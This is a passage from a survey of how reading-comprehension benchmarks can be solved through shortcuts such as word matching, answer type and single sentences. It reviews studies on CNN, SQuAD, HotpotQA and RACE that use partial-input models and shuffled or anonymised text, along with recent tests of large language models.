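On the development set, which researchers use to check a model before the final test, the large model scored 15 F1 points higher with the background than without it. So the passages do contain information that a model can use, and the near-tie on the test set does not show that they are redundant. Only two people wrote the questions in each of these sets, so much of the difference between the sets may come from the writers. The base model, however, scored 5.8 points higher on the development set without the background, another case of a full-input model failing to use the extra information.

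The human score of 89.0 comes from experts who had the background passage. Lin and colleagues did not test people without it, although someone who remembers school biology could probably answer the question about the flowers from the situation alone.

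## Simple models and models that read only a fragment

Kaushik and Lipton found that models do poorly on CNN and SQuAD when given only the question or only the passage. A model given both might still need only to match a few words around the gap in the question, or to read one sentence of the passage. Researchers test this with models that receive both parts but can use them only in a limited way. When such a model does well, they can identify a cue that is enough for many of the questions, or set an upper limit on how much text the questions require, which they can't do by withholding the whole passage.

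### Eight features on CNN

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning suspected that the baselines Hermann and colleagues had published were weak. They built a classifier that describes each candidate entity by eight features:

1. whether the entity occurs in the passage
2. whether it occurs in the question
3. how often it occurs in the passage
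4. where in the passage it first occurs
5. whether the one or two words on either side of the gap also appear next to the entity in the passage
6. how close the other words of the question come to the entity in the passage
7. whether the entity shares a sentence with another entity or a verb from the question
8. whether the entity has the same grammatical relation to some word as the gap has in the question

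A ranking algorithm made of decision trees learns how to combine these features so that the right entity comes out on top. It scored 67.9% on the CNN test set, against 63.0% for the Attentive Reader, a neural network by Hermann and colleagues that weights passage words by their relevance to the question. The best earlier single system, a memory network by Hill and colleagues, had scored 66.8%. (On the Daily Mail half of the data the classifier did not win: it scored 68.3%, and the Attentive Reader 69.0%.)

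Hill and colleagues' network compared the five-word window around the gap with the five-word window around each candidate and did not use the rest of the question.

The classifier has a normalised gap of 0.87 relative to the gated attention reader's 77.8%. The passage-only and question-only baselines on CNN had gaps of 0.47 and 0.29. So CNN requires both the question and the passage, as Kaushik and Lipton concluded, but a classifier using a few surface features that connect the two achieves most of a strong network's accuracy.

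To find out which features mattered, Chen, Bolton and Manning removed them one at a time. Accuracy on the development set fell from 67.1% to 60.5% without the match of neighbouring words (feature 5) and to 63.7% without frequency (feature 3). Removing any other feature lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Removing feature 1 changed nothing, which makes sense because all the candidates come from the passage.

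The eight drops add up to only 15.6 points, although the classifier is more than 60 points above chance. The features overlap. An entity with the same neighbours as the gap is usually also close to other question words, so when one feature is removed, the remaining ones compensate. The ablation ranks the cues but does not measure how well word matching would do alone.

### What the CNN items require

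Chen, Bolton and Manning also sorted 100 development items by hand and checked which ones the classifier and their neural network answered correctly. The network is a simplified Attentive Reader that scored 73.6% on the test set.

| What the item requires | Items | Classifier correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
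| Using a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because of coreference errors | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

In one exact-match item, the question is "it's clear ent0 is leaning toward" followed by a gap, and the passage repeats the phrase with the answer in place. Only two items require more than one sentence. One reason may be that software had already replaced the different mentions of a person with a single code, so a reader rarely has to go back to an earlier sentence to identify someone. The coreference errors in the table occurred where the software linked the wrong mentions.

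By this count, a careful reader could not be sure of the answer to a quarter of the items, so the ceiling is near 75%, plus a few lucky guesses. With only 100 items, the estimate has a standard error of about four points. The gated reader's 77.8% is therefore about as high as we can expect a score on CNN to go, and the 22% it gets wrong should not be taken as room for better reading. On the 75 answerable items, the classifier gets 60 right and the network gets 70. Most of the network's lead comes from paraphrases, where the classifier's word matching fails.

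### Answer type and nearby words on SQuAD

SQuAD has no list of candidate answers, so even a simple model has to find where the answer begins and ends. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) proposed that many SQuAD questions can be answered with a simple rule, which is to pick a phrase of the type the question asks for that is close to words from the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists two palaces and the church, each with dates in brackets. The rule finds the correct answer, 1688–1692, by taking the dates next to the church's name, without connecting the two sentences as a careful reader would.

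The first of their two systems follows the rule closely. It considers every phrase of up to ten words, compares it with the question word (or with the noun after "what" or "which"), and counts the words from the question that occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It scored 56.2 F1 on the development set, about five points above the logistic regression that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with the dataset.

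The second system, FastQA, reads the passage with a recurrent network. Each passage word comes with two extra numbers, one marking whether the word also occurs in the question and one measuring how similar it is to the question's words. FastQA leaves out the interaction layer, where most systems of the time compared every passage word with every question word. On the test set it scored 77.1 F1, while the best single system on the leaderboard in December 2016 scored 77.9. Adding an interaction layer raised FastQA's score to 78.9.

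The two extra numbers matter far more than that layer. Removing both from a slightly smaller version of FastQA lowered F1 on the development set from 74.9 to 58.2. Restoring only the yes/no marker raised it to 71.8.

Weissenborn and colleagues judged that the rule covers 44 of 50 correct answers they inspected, and concluded that FastQA, and probably other models too, had mostly learned the rule. The correct answers are weak evidence for this, since someone who understood the passage would also choose the dates next to the church's name. The errors are better evidence, and the rule accounts for 35 of the 55 they examined. When asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which is also a date and close to "Fresno" and "temperature". But the system that applies the rule most directly scores 20 F1 points lower than FastQA on the development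 set. FastQA's recurrent network either applies the rule much more precisely or does something beyond it, and the experiments do not show which.

### The first words of the question

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) turned a similar pair of cues into tests for 12 datasets. The first test gives a model the whole passage but only the first k words of the question. The second uses the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. They used the gated attention reader for multiple-choice datasets and BiDAF for the rest. Both networks compare the question and the passage word by word.

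One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage contains a single date, November 2014, and BiDAF gives that date whether it receives the whole question or only the word "When".

The table shows ten of the datasets. Scores are F1 for the first four, Rouge-L (another measure of word overlap) for the next two, and accuracy for the last four.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Full question | k = 4 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
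|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Readers of the passage | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | Readers of a news headline | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | Quizzes | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo (WikiHop) | Knowledge-base entries | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| MS MARCO | Web searches | 36.4 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| NarrativeQA | Readers of a plot summary | 43.7 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
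| MCTest | Readers of a short story | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| RACE | English exams | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCScript | Everyday scenarios | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| ARC Easy | Science exams | 43.9 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 35.3 |

SQuAD questions average about 12 words. BiDAF keeps 58% of its F1 when given only the first four words of the question, and 19% when given only the first. Sugawara and colleagues apparently shortened the questions only at test time, so a model retrained on the shortened questions might do better.

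Each QAngaroo question is a relation followed by an entity, as in "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first word therefore gives the whole relation, and BiDAF scores 47.5 when it sees only that word. In this example, it apparently looks for a country. Including the rest of the question adds only 1.8 points.

On MCTest, the gated reader scores 34.9% with one word of the question and 34.3% with all of it. The 0.6-point difference is noise on 840 questions. Sugawara and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are too difficult for the reader to benefit from seeing them whole. The result could equally reflect a poorly trained reader, like the memory network on CBT. MCTest has only 660 stories to learn from, and an earlier network had reached 43.2% on it.

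The gated reader scores well above chance on most of the multiple-choice datasets even when it sees only one word of the question. On RACE, where chance is 25%, the normalised gap at k = 1 is 0.64. The answer type is unlikely to be the cue here, because all the options usually have the right type. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that wrong options often appear in the passage less than the correct one, or not at all.

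### One sentence of the passage

To find the passage sentence most similar to each question, Sugawara and colleagues reduced words to their stems, dropped common words like "the", and counted how many of the question's words each sentence contains. On SQuAD, the sentence with the most overlap contains the answer for 76.3% of questions. On these questions, BiDAF scores 80.6 F1 with the whole passage and 82.8 with only that sentence. If BiDAF were given only the most similar sentence for every question, it would therefore score at least 63 F1 overall (0.763 × 82.8), over four-fifths of the 77.2 it scores with whole passages.

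A better sentence selector closes most of the remaining difference. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, trained a selector that scores each sentence separately against the question. The top-scoring sentence contains the answer for 91.2% of SQuAD questions. A reader given only this sentence reaches 78.7 F1, compared with 79.9 when given the full passage. The gap is larger for a stronger reader, DCN+, which reaches 79.2 F1 from one sentence and 83.1 from the full passage.

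When given only the sentence known to contain the answer, DCN+ scored 85.1 F1, two points more than with the full passage. This score is inflated because the answer was used to choose the sentence, which rules out every candidate elsewhere in the text. The selector has to choose without knowing the answer.

Min, Zhong and colleagues also read 50 SQuAD questions themselves. One could not be answered from the passage, and 92% of the others needed only one sentence. These results are better evidence that one sentence is usually enough than the last-sentence test on CBT, because the model in that test was too weak to benefit from a full passage.

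SQuAD passages have only about five sentences, so the finding may not hold for longer texts. TriviaQA passages average 488 sentences, but in a similar sample, 95% of the questions with an answer in the passage needed at most two sentences. Such a test is hard because a model has to find those sentences.

### Why scores on the "hard" subsets are so low

Sugawara and colleagues combined their two tests to split each dataset into an easy and a hard subset. A question is hard if the model scores zero on it when the question is cut to its first two words, and the answer is not in the sentence most similar to the question. All other questions are easy.

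| Dataset | Chance | All questions | Hard subset | Share of questions in hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | – | 77.2 | 45.2 | 15.7% |
| QAngaroo (F1) | – | 49.3 | 2.6 | 36.9% |
| NarrativeQA (Rouge-L) | – | 43.7 | 39.6 | 28.2% |
| MCTest | 25% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 62.4% |
| RACE | 25% | 42.7% | 23.5% | 58.8% |
| MCScript | 50% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| ARC Easy | 25% | 43.9% | 20.6% | 53.9% |
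| ARC Challenge | 25% | 30.1% | 15.6% | 66.4% |

Sugawara and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overestimated these models. But on all five multiple-choice datasets, the score on the hard subset is below chance. Difficult questions alone would not normally cause this, because random guessing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The low scores come partly from how the subsets were selected.

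A model that ignores everything after the second word of a question might get 140 of 400 questions right. Shortening the questions to two words would not change its answers, so the same 140 would go into the easy subset. The model would then score zero on the remaining 260, even if they were no harder than the rest. A model that guessed at random each time would get about 25% of the remaining questions right. The gated reader's 4.3% on MCTest is much closer to zero, because the reader mostly gives the same answers with two words as with the full question, and the hard subset contains the questions it got wrong with two words.

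On SQuAD, one can partly separate selection from difficulty, because whether the answer is in the most similar sentence depends only on the text, not on what BiDAF answered. BiDAF scores 66.4 F1 on questions whose answer is outside that sentence, about 11 points below its overall score. Removing questions that it can partly answer from two words lowers the score by another 21 points, but this drop reflects both difficulty and selection. Testing a different model on the same subset would reduce the problem, since that model's lucky guesses were not used to choose the questions.

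The published subsets also do not fully match their definition. On ARC Easy, 48.7% of answers are in the most similar sentence, so at most 51.3% of the questions can be hard, but the table lists 53.9%. The hard share of ARC Challenge exceeds its limit by about one percentage point.

The better evidence that the subsets differ in difficulty comes from reading the questions. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 questions from each subset without knowing which subset they came from. In 10 of the 12 datasets, word matching was sufficient more often for the easy questions, while the hard questions more often required background knowledge. On SQuAD, word matching was sufficient for 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones.

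In some datasets, the hard subsets also contain more faulty questions. In the sample from ARC Easy, the passage did not support the answer to 30% of the hard questions, compared with 3% of the easy ones. Sugawara and colleagues advise against using the hard subsets as new benchmarks because such filtering may create new biases.

### Multi-hop questions, one sentence or paragraph at a time

Some datasets are designed to prevent questions from being answered with a single sentence. In a multi-hop question, the reader has to find a fact in one text and use it to look up another. HotpotQA contains about 113,000 such questions. In its standard form, each question comes with the two Wikipedia paragraphs it was written for and eight distractor paragraphs that should not help. In WikiHop, the part of QAngaroo used above, the reader gets a relation and an entity and picks the answer from a list of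 candidates.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) built models that score each sentence against the question without access to any other sentence, so the models cannot combine facts from different sentences. The better of two versions picked a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, where random picks would be right 6.5% and 5.4% of the time. On SQuAD, it picked a sentence containing the answer for 88.0% of questions.

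One HotpotQA question asks in which city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. Answering it is meant to take two steps, from the family to the Oberoi Group and from the group to Delhi. But the sentence that names Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it directly by word overlap.

The sentence model's 57.2% on HotpotQA cannot be compared with the 56.5 F1 of BiDAF++, an extended BiDAF that reads everything, because the sentence model is scored only on finding the right sentence and BiDAF++ is scored on the answer itself. Chen and Durrett remark that BiDAF++ does worse than the sentence model, though they point out that finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer. Their evidence on WikiHop is stronger. A model that saw the question and the candidate answers but no passage scored 59.7%, between two multi-hop systems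 at 56.0% and 62.8%. The best system in their comparison scored 64.8%.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested a model that runs BERT separately on each of the ten paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question. For each paragraph, BERT produces a possible answer and a score for "no answer here", and the model returns the answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest. It reached 67.1 F1 on the validation set. The best system on the leaderboard at the time had 69.8 F1 on the test set.

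A question about a nature reserve illustrates how one paragraph can be enough. It asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was established to protect. The intended solution takes two steps:

1. The paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve states that it protects the habitat of the bonobo.
2. The paragraph on the bonobo states that people formerly called it the pygmy chimpanzee.

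The eight distractors describe other reserves and parks, a French commune and some small islands. Only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal, and it contains the words "formerly called". A reader can skip the first step and find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name. The distractors are weak because HotpotQA's makers chose them by word overlap with the question, and "Réserve Naturelle" matches paragraphs about nature reserves rather than animals. One distractor about another ape with an old name would have made the Lomako paragraph necessary.

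Min and colleagues sorted 100 "bridge" questions, in which an entity links the two paragraphs as the bonobo does here. They judged that 27% require both paragraphs and that 35% need only one because the distractors are weak. Another 26% contain redundant information, so part of the question is enough whatever the distractors are. A further 8% do not involve two steps, and the remaining 4% have faulty answers.

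They also gave people 200 bridge questions without the paragraph needed for the first step. This group scored 82.1 F1, and a different group that saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. A difference of about five points is surprisingly small if 27% of the questions require both paragraphs. Some readers may have known the missing fact or guessed among the two or three possible answers of the right type.

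Much of the score again comes from answer type. When the question was cut to five words starting from "what", "who" or a similar word, the single-paragraph model still scored 52.1 F1. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. On the 45% of these that always require both paragraphs, the model scored 54.5 F1, close to guessing between two answers. The benchmark's weakness is therefore mostly in the bridge questions.

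### Stronger distractors

Min and colleagues tested whether better distractors would force a model to read both paragraphs. For each question, they took 50 similar paragraphs and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model scored as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8 with these distractors, but recovered to 60.1 after training on distractors chosen in the same way.

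The drop has the same flaw as the hard subsets, since the distractors were selected for fooling that particular model. The recovery tells us more about the dataset: a model that still cannot combine paragraphs found other cues. (It may also have benefited from facing distractors picked to fool its predecessor rather than itself.)

Drawing distractors from all of Wikipedia lowered the score to 38.4 F1, mostly because the search engine failed to find the right paragraphs. When the two correct paragraphs were added to 500 retrieved ones, the model scored 53.1 F1. Later dataset makers tried to remove such shortcuts by building multi-hop questions from simpler ones.

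In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) designed distractors for large language models. They changed a detail in one step of a HotpotQA question and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs that lead from the changed detail to a wrong answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 combat game developed by Bally Midway. GPT-4 correctly answered Adam Dawes. After the researchers added paragraphs about a similar game by Atari and its 2003 remake, GPT-4 instead named the invented creator of that remake. Such paragraphs lowered the tested models' F1 by up to 45% of its original value. The added paragraphs contain both connected steps and an answer of the right type, so only the detail about the developer rules that answer out.

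### Language models that read in pieces

Withholding one paragraph is a less clean test for language models, because they may be able to supply the missing fact without it. *GRASP* reports that Gemini does surprisingly well on HotpotQA without any passage. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) therefore first tests whether the model can supply the missing fact unaided, then removes the paragraph that contains it. When models could not supply the fact, their accuracy on two-step questions generally fell. For models without fine-tuning, it fell less on three- and four-step questions. Fine-tuned models became more accurate on four-step questions, so they were evidently answering without the complete chain of facts.

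*ChunkRank* (2026) compares reading a whole document at once with reading it in separate pieces and taking the first answer found. On Natural Questions, where one place in the text is usually enough to answer a question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.0 with the whole document and 36.0 with pieces. On 136 HotpotQA questions, it scored 55.1 with the whole document and 34.6 with pieces of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

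This loss is much larger than the gap between the single-paragraph BERT and the multi-hop systems of 2019, which nearly tied. The BERT model was trained on HotpotQA, so it could learn which kinds of paragraph tend to hold the answer, and it compared all ten before choosing. Taking the first answer gives up that advantage. How much a fragment reader loses depends on how it was trained and how it picks its fragment, as well as on the questions.

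In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested models on much longer texts. They let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look up parts of the input with a tool and regularly condense what they had read. The models usually had no more than 16,000 to 50,000 tokens in view, yet they lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks, including LOONG, whose questions draw on several complete reports, legal cases or papers. Unlike a model that gets one sentence, these models could go back for more text and carry notes from one part to the next. They did not need to see the whole text at once, but they may still have needed facts from many parts of it.

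## Tests on shuffled, anonymised and thinned-out text

Some tests give a model only one sentence of a passage, in normal English. Others alter the language throughout the passage by scrambling the words, deleting some of them or replacing them all with codes. If a model still answers a question correctly, the question did not depend on what the alteration removed. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, designed 12 tests of this kind and ran them on ten datasets.

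### Twelve skills and twelve kinds of damage

Sugawara and colleagues listed skills that a reader might need and paired each one with an ablation that removes the information that skill uses. The last column of the table shows how much of its original score BERT-large kept, on average, after each ablation.

| Skill | Change to the text | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising question words | Keep only words like "who" and "how" in the question | 53.2% |
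| Recognising content words | Delete content words from the passage | 51.4% |
| Recognising function words | Delete function words from the passage | 89.2% |
| Recognising vocabulary | Replace every word with its part of speech and a number | 47.4% |
| Attending to the whole passage | Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 69.6% |
| Recognising word order | Shuffle all the words in the passage | 61.6% |
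| Grasping how a sentence fits together | Shuffle the words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Relating sentences to each other | Shuffle the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic | Replace numbers with random ones | 97.2% |
| Explicit logic | Delete words like "not", "every" and "if" | 98.7% |
| Resolving pronouns | Delete personal and possessive pronouns | 99.1% |
| Explicit causality | Delete words like "because" and "therefore" | 99.6% |

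Function words are common words such as "the", "of" and "she", taken from a standard list, and all other words count as content words. In five of the datasets the answer is a span: SQuAD, HotpotQA, CoQA, DuoRC and SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. The other five are multiple-choice: RACE, MCTest, ARC Challenge, MultiRC and SWAG. The researchers trained BERT on intact text and altered only the test text, except when they replaced words with codes. For that test, they trained it on coded text.

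### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

Sugawara and colleagues count a test item as solvable without a skill if a model answers it correctly both before and after they remove the information the skill needs. One successful model is enough, because they claim only that the item can be answered without the skill. If a model gets the changed item wrong, another might still get it right.

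In one CoQA story, a lady puts corn out for a squirrel to eat and later feeds it peanuts. Asked what she put out, BERT correctly answers "corn", but it answers "peanuts" when the function words are removed. A person who saw only roughly "put corn squirrel eat" would probably still say corn, so BERT's mistake does not show that the question requires function words.

The rule is less reliable on multiple-choice tests, where a model can answer the damaged item correctly by luck. It also covers only questions that the model answers correctly on intact text. BERT got 52.7% of ARC Challenge and 68.8% of RACE right, so the method leaves nearly half of the first and almost a third of the second unexamined. The unexamined questions may well include those that require grammar or logic. Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their conclusion to questions that models already solve.

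### How BERT scored

The next table gives F1 for SQuAD and HotpotQA and accuracy for the rest, where chance is 25%.

| Text given to BERT | SQuAD | HotpotQA | RACE | MCTest | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 52.7 |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 80.3 | 48.0 |
| Function words only | 17.4 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 32.2 | 44.0 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 |
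| Words shuffled across the passage | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 47.4 |
| Sentence order shuffled | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8 | 82.5 | 50.3 |
| Words replaced by codes | 61.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| No question | 12.0 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| No passage | – | – | 41.0 | 32.5 | 40.3 |
| Neither | – | – | 34.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 |

Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most of the questions BERT solves do not require grammar or complex reasoning. BERT's results on text reduced to content words are good evidence for this, especially on SQuAD, where it cannot choose from a short list of options.

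On the multiple-choice tests, models can earn part of the score without the passage. BERT gets 41.0% on RACE with no passage, and the intact passages add 27.8 points. It keeps 76% of that gain when the passages contain only content words, 67% when words are shuffled within sentences, and 38% when the passages are fully shuffled. As shares of the whole score, the same results are 90%, 87% and 75%. Word order therefore matters more on RACE than the published percentages suggest.

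The no-passage scores also explain why BERT exceeds 40% on RACE and ARC with function words alone, a result far above chance that Sugawara and colleagues call remarkable. BERT exceeds 40% on both without any passage, so the function words add only 2.2 points on RACE and 3.7 on ARC.

On RACE and MCTest, BERT's score drops less without the question than without the passage. BERT can still compare the options with the passage, and often only one fits it. On ARC, removing the question lowers the score slightly more than removing the passage, perhaps because BERT has already learned some of the science. With only the options, BERT scores above chance on all three tests, though only narrowly on ARC.

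The average for SQuAD 2.0 also needs careful interpretation because about half of the questions have no answer in the passage. BERT normally scores 81.9 F1, and a model that always responds "no answer" scores 50.1, or 61% of that. Shuffling the words of each passage lowers BERT's F1 from 81.9 to 52.4 overall, but from 82.6 to 9.1 on questions that have an answer.

Deleting logical or causal words barely lowers the scores, but these two tests are weak evidence about whether the questions require reasoning, because the passages contain few such words. An average SQuAD passage has 2.1 of the logical words and 1.4 of the causal ones, and for a third of the questions the passage has no causal word. A reader can also often infer a cause when "because" is missing.

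Shuffling sentences lowers the score most on HotpotQA, by 15.6% of the original. This may be because answering the questions requires connecting neighbouring sentences, but BERT's input limit could also contribute. HotpotQA passages average about 1,200 tokens and BERT processed them in windows of 512, so shuffling can move two related sentences into different windows.

### Replacing every word with a code

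The anonymisation test replaces words with tags such as "noun27" or "verb4". A word keeps the same tag throughout a passage and its question, but gets a different one in the next passage. BERT's input shows which words recur and what part of speech they are, but not what they mean. The vocabulary has 248 tokens.

One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858 in Lourdes. When tags replace the words, the question contains "noun7 noun8", an adverb and "verb4". The passage contains the same two nouns, a different adverb and "verb4", followed by a preposition and "noun27 noun28 noun29". BERT picks those last three tags, which stand for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. It can find the answer by matching the pattern, without knowing what "appear" means.

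BERT scores 61.2 F1 on coded SQuAD, two-thirds of its normal score. Hermann and colleagues had replaced only names with codes, but this test also replaces verbs and adjectives. The result is strong evidence that a model can answer many SQuAD questions by matching recurring words and grammatical patterns.

BERT scores much lower on coded text from HotpotQA, at 16.8 F1, mostly because of the distractor paragraphs. Without them, it scores 56.4 F1 on coded text and 76.3 on intact text. The distractors make the passage longer, so more places in it fit the same pattern.

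When words are replaced with codes, BERT's accuracy on RACE, MCTest and SWAG drops almost to chance. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice datasets may therefore be better suited to testing understanding beyond pattern matching. If an answer option paraphrases the passage, its codes don't match any in the passage, so a model could connect the two only through the meanings of the words. By the researchers' own rule, however, a failure shows little. BERT had to learn the codes from each dataset's training questions, with limited help from its earlier training on English.

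### Retraining on the damaged text

BERT scores lower on damaged text partly because it was not trained on such text. When Sugawara and colleagues trained it on text with the same damage, it kept 92.5% of its original score with content words only (up from 89.2%), 91.8% with words shuffled within sentences (up from 78.5%) and 80.1% with words shuffled across the passage (up from 61.6%). On fully shuffled SQuAD passages, F1 rose from 35.9 to 68.0. Retraining on content words or on shuffled sentences did not improve scores on RACE, apparently because training had not converged.

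Some of the gains on span datasets may come from how the researchers shuffled the text. To keep the answer in one piece, they cut the text into segments as long as the correct answer and shuffled those. Unlike random shuffling, this adds information about the answer. A three-word answer stays whole while many other phrases break apart, so a retrained model could learn to look for an unbroken phrase. This could explain why BERT scored 66.8 F1 on HotpotQA after retraining on shuffled sentences, 3.2 points more than on intact text. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because they have no answer span to keep whole.

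### Can people still answer?

Sugawara and colleagues also checked whether people could solve the damaged questions. They sampled 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE that BERT had answered correctly on intact text. They counted a question as solvable if a person could find a reasonable justification for the answer in the damaged passage.

| Damage | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT | RACE, people | RACE, BERT |
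|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Words replaced by codes | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |

Comparing people with the model gives four possible outcomes for each question.

| People | Model | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Can solve it | Can solve it | The question is easy and does not require the skill |
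| Can solve it | Cannot solve it | The model does not reach its answers the way people do |
| Cannot solve it | Can solve it | The model uses clues that people do not notice |
| Cannot solve it | Cannot solve it | The question may require the skill |

To test a skill, a benchmark needs questions that neither people nor the model can solve without it. Both could solve most questions from content words alone, so those questions did not require function words. On RACE with fully shuffled passages, people could solve six questions and BERT 15, so at least nine were solvable only by BERT and at most five by neither.

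With 20 questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to 11 points, so most of the differences in the table could be noise. The gap between people's 30% and BERT's 75% is too large for that, but the scores are not directly comparable because people had to find a justification, while BERT only had to pick the right option. If people had guessed on the 14 questions they could not solve, they would have scored about 48%. On coded RACE passages, BERT's 25% is what guessing would give, so its lead over people is not evidence of hidden clues.

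One of the shuffled RACE passages is about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who calls up each pupil individually to express admiration. BERT correctly chose "He praises his students one by one" from the scrambled text. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT exploits biases in the options and in how they relate to the passage. The options probably help a lot, since BERT answers 60% as many RACE questions correctly with no passage as with an intact one. But BERT may also have connected "individually" with "one by one" and "admiration" with "praises". Matching words this way is a crude kind of reading, and people find it tedious when several hundred words are scrambled.

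Newer models can extract information from scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested this on the reasoning that language models write out before answering problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models scored 62–90% when given that reasoning with its words shuffled, but at most 3% when given random words instead. A model that succeeds on scrambled text where people fail may therefore just be better at reading it.

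Readers may also restore what the researchers removed. If someone mentally fills in a missing "before" and uses it to answer, the question did require that word. Sugawara and colleagues found that people could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but judged none of those words necessary for the answer. The researchers admit that it is hard to ignore a word after guessing it.

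The same concern applies more strongly to large language models. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models could often make sense of English texts in which most or all of the content words had been replaced with nonsense. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026), a model turned "At the ghybe of the swuint" back into "At the start of the story". A model that answers a damaged question correctly may therefore have repaired the text first.

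### Large language models on damaged text

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated tests of this kind with eight large language models, mainly on natural language inference. In MNLI, which is crowdsourced like SNLI, words like "never" in the hypothesis often signal a contradiction. ANLI, a newer dataset, has fewer such clues because annotators wrote its sentences to fool strong models.

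With all nouns removed, the seven models that answer directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance score on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. RoBERTa, which was trained on the task, kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. The share kept therefore depends more on the benchmark than on the model. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

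Damaged text also makes language models favour a single answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept only 22% of its above-chance score by raw accuracy, but 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference. Retraining helped BERT, but showing models five examples with the nouns removed helped no more than showing them five intact examples.

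MNLI has been online for years, so the models may have memorised its items. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, the eight models still scored 50–75% on items written in MNLI's style and 37–57% on items written without its clues. When only nouns and verbs remained, which also removes words like "never", the seven models tested scored lower on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%). Memorisation cannot explain this pattern because the items are new, but shortcuts can. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, such as length, and most items had only one annotator.

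Their closest test to reading comprehension used BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine with supporting passages. They altered only the passages. With just the nouns and verbs left, five models kept 83–96% of their above-chance score, which resembles the BERT result. But they kept 64–89% with no passage, most likely because of prior knowledge of biomedicine. Relative to the no-passage score, the thinned-out passages preserved 51–73% of the gain from intact passages for four of the models. For the fifth, GPT-4o, the gain was too small for a reliable estimate. Sugawara and colleagues had foreseen that a model might answer from prior knowledge, and proposed using fictional texts.

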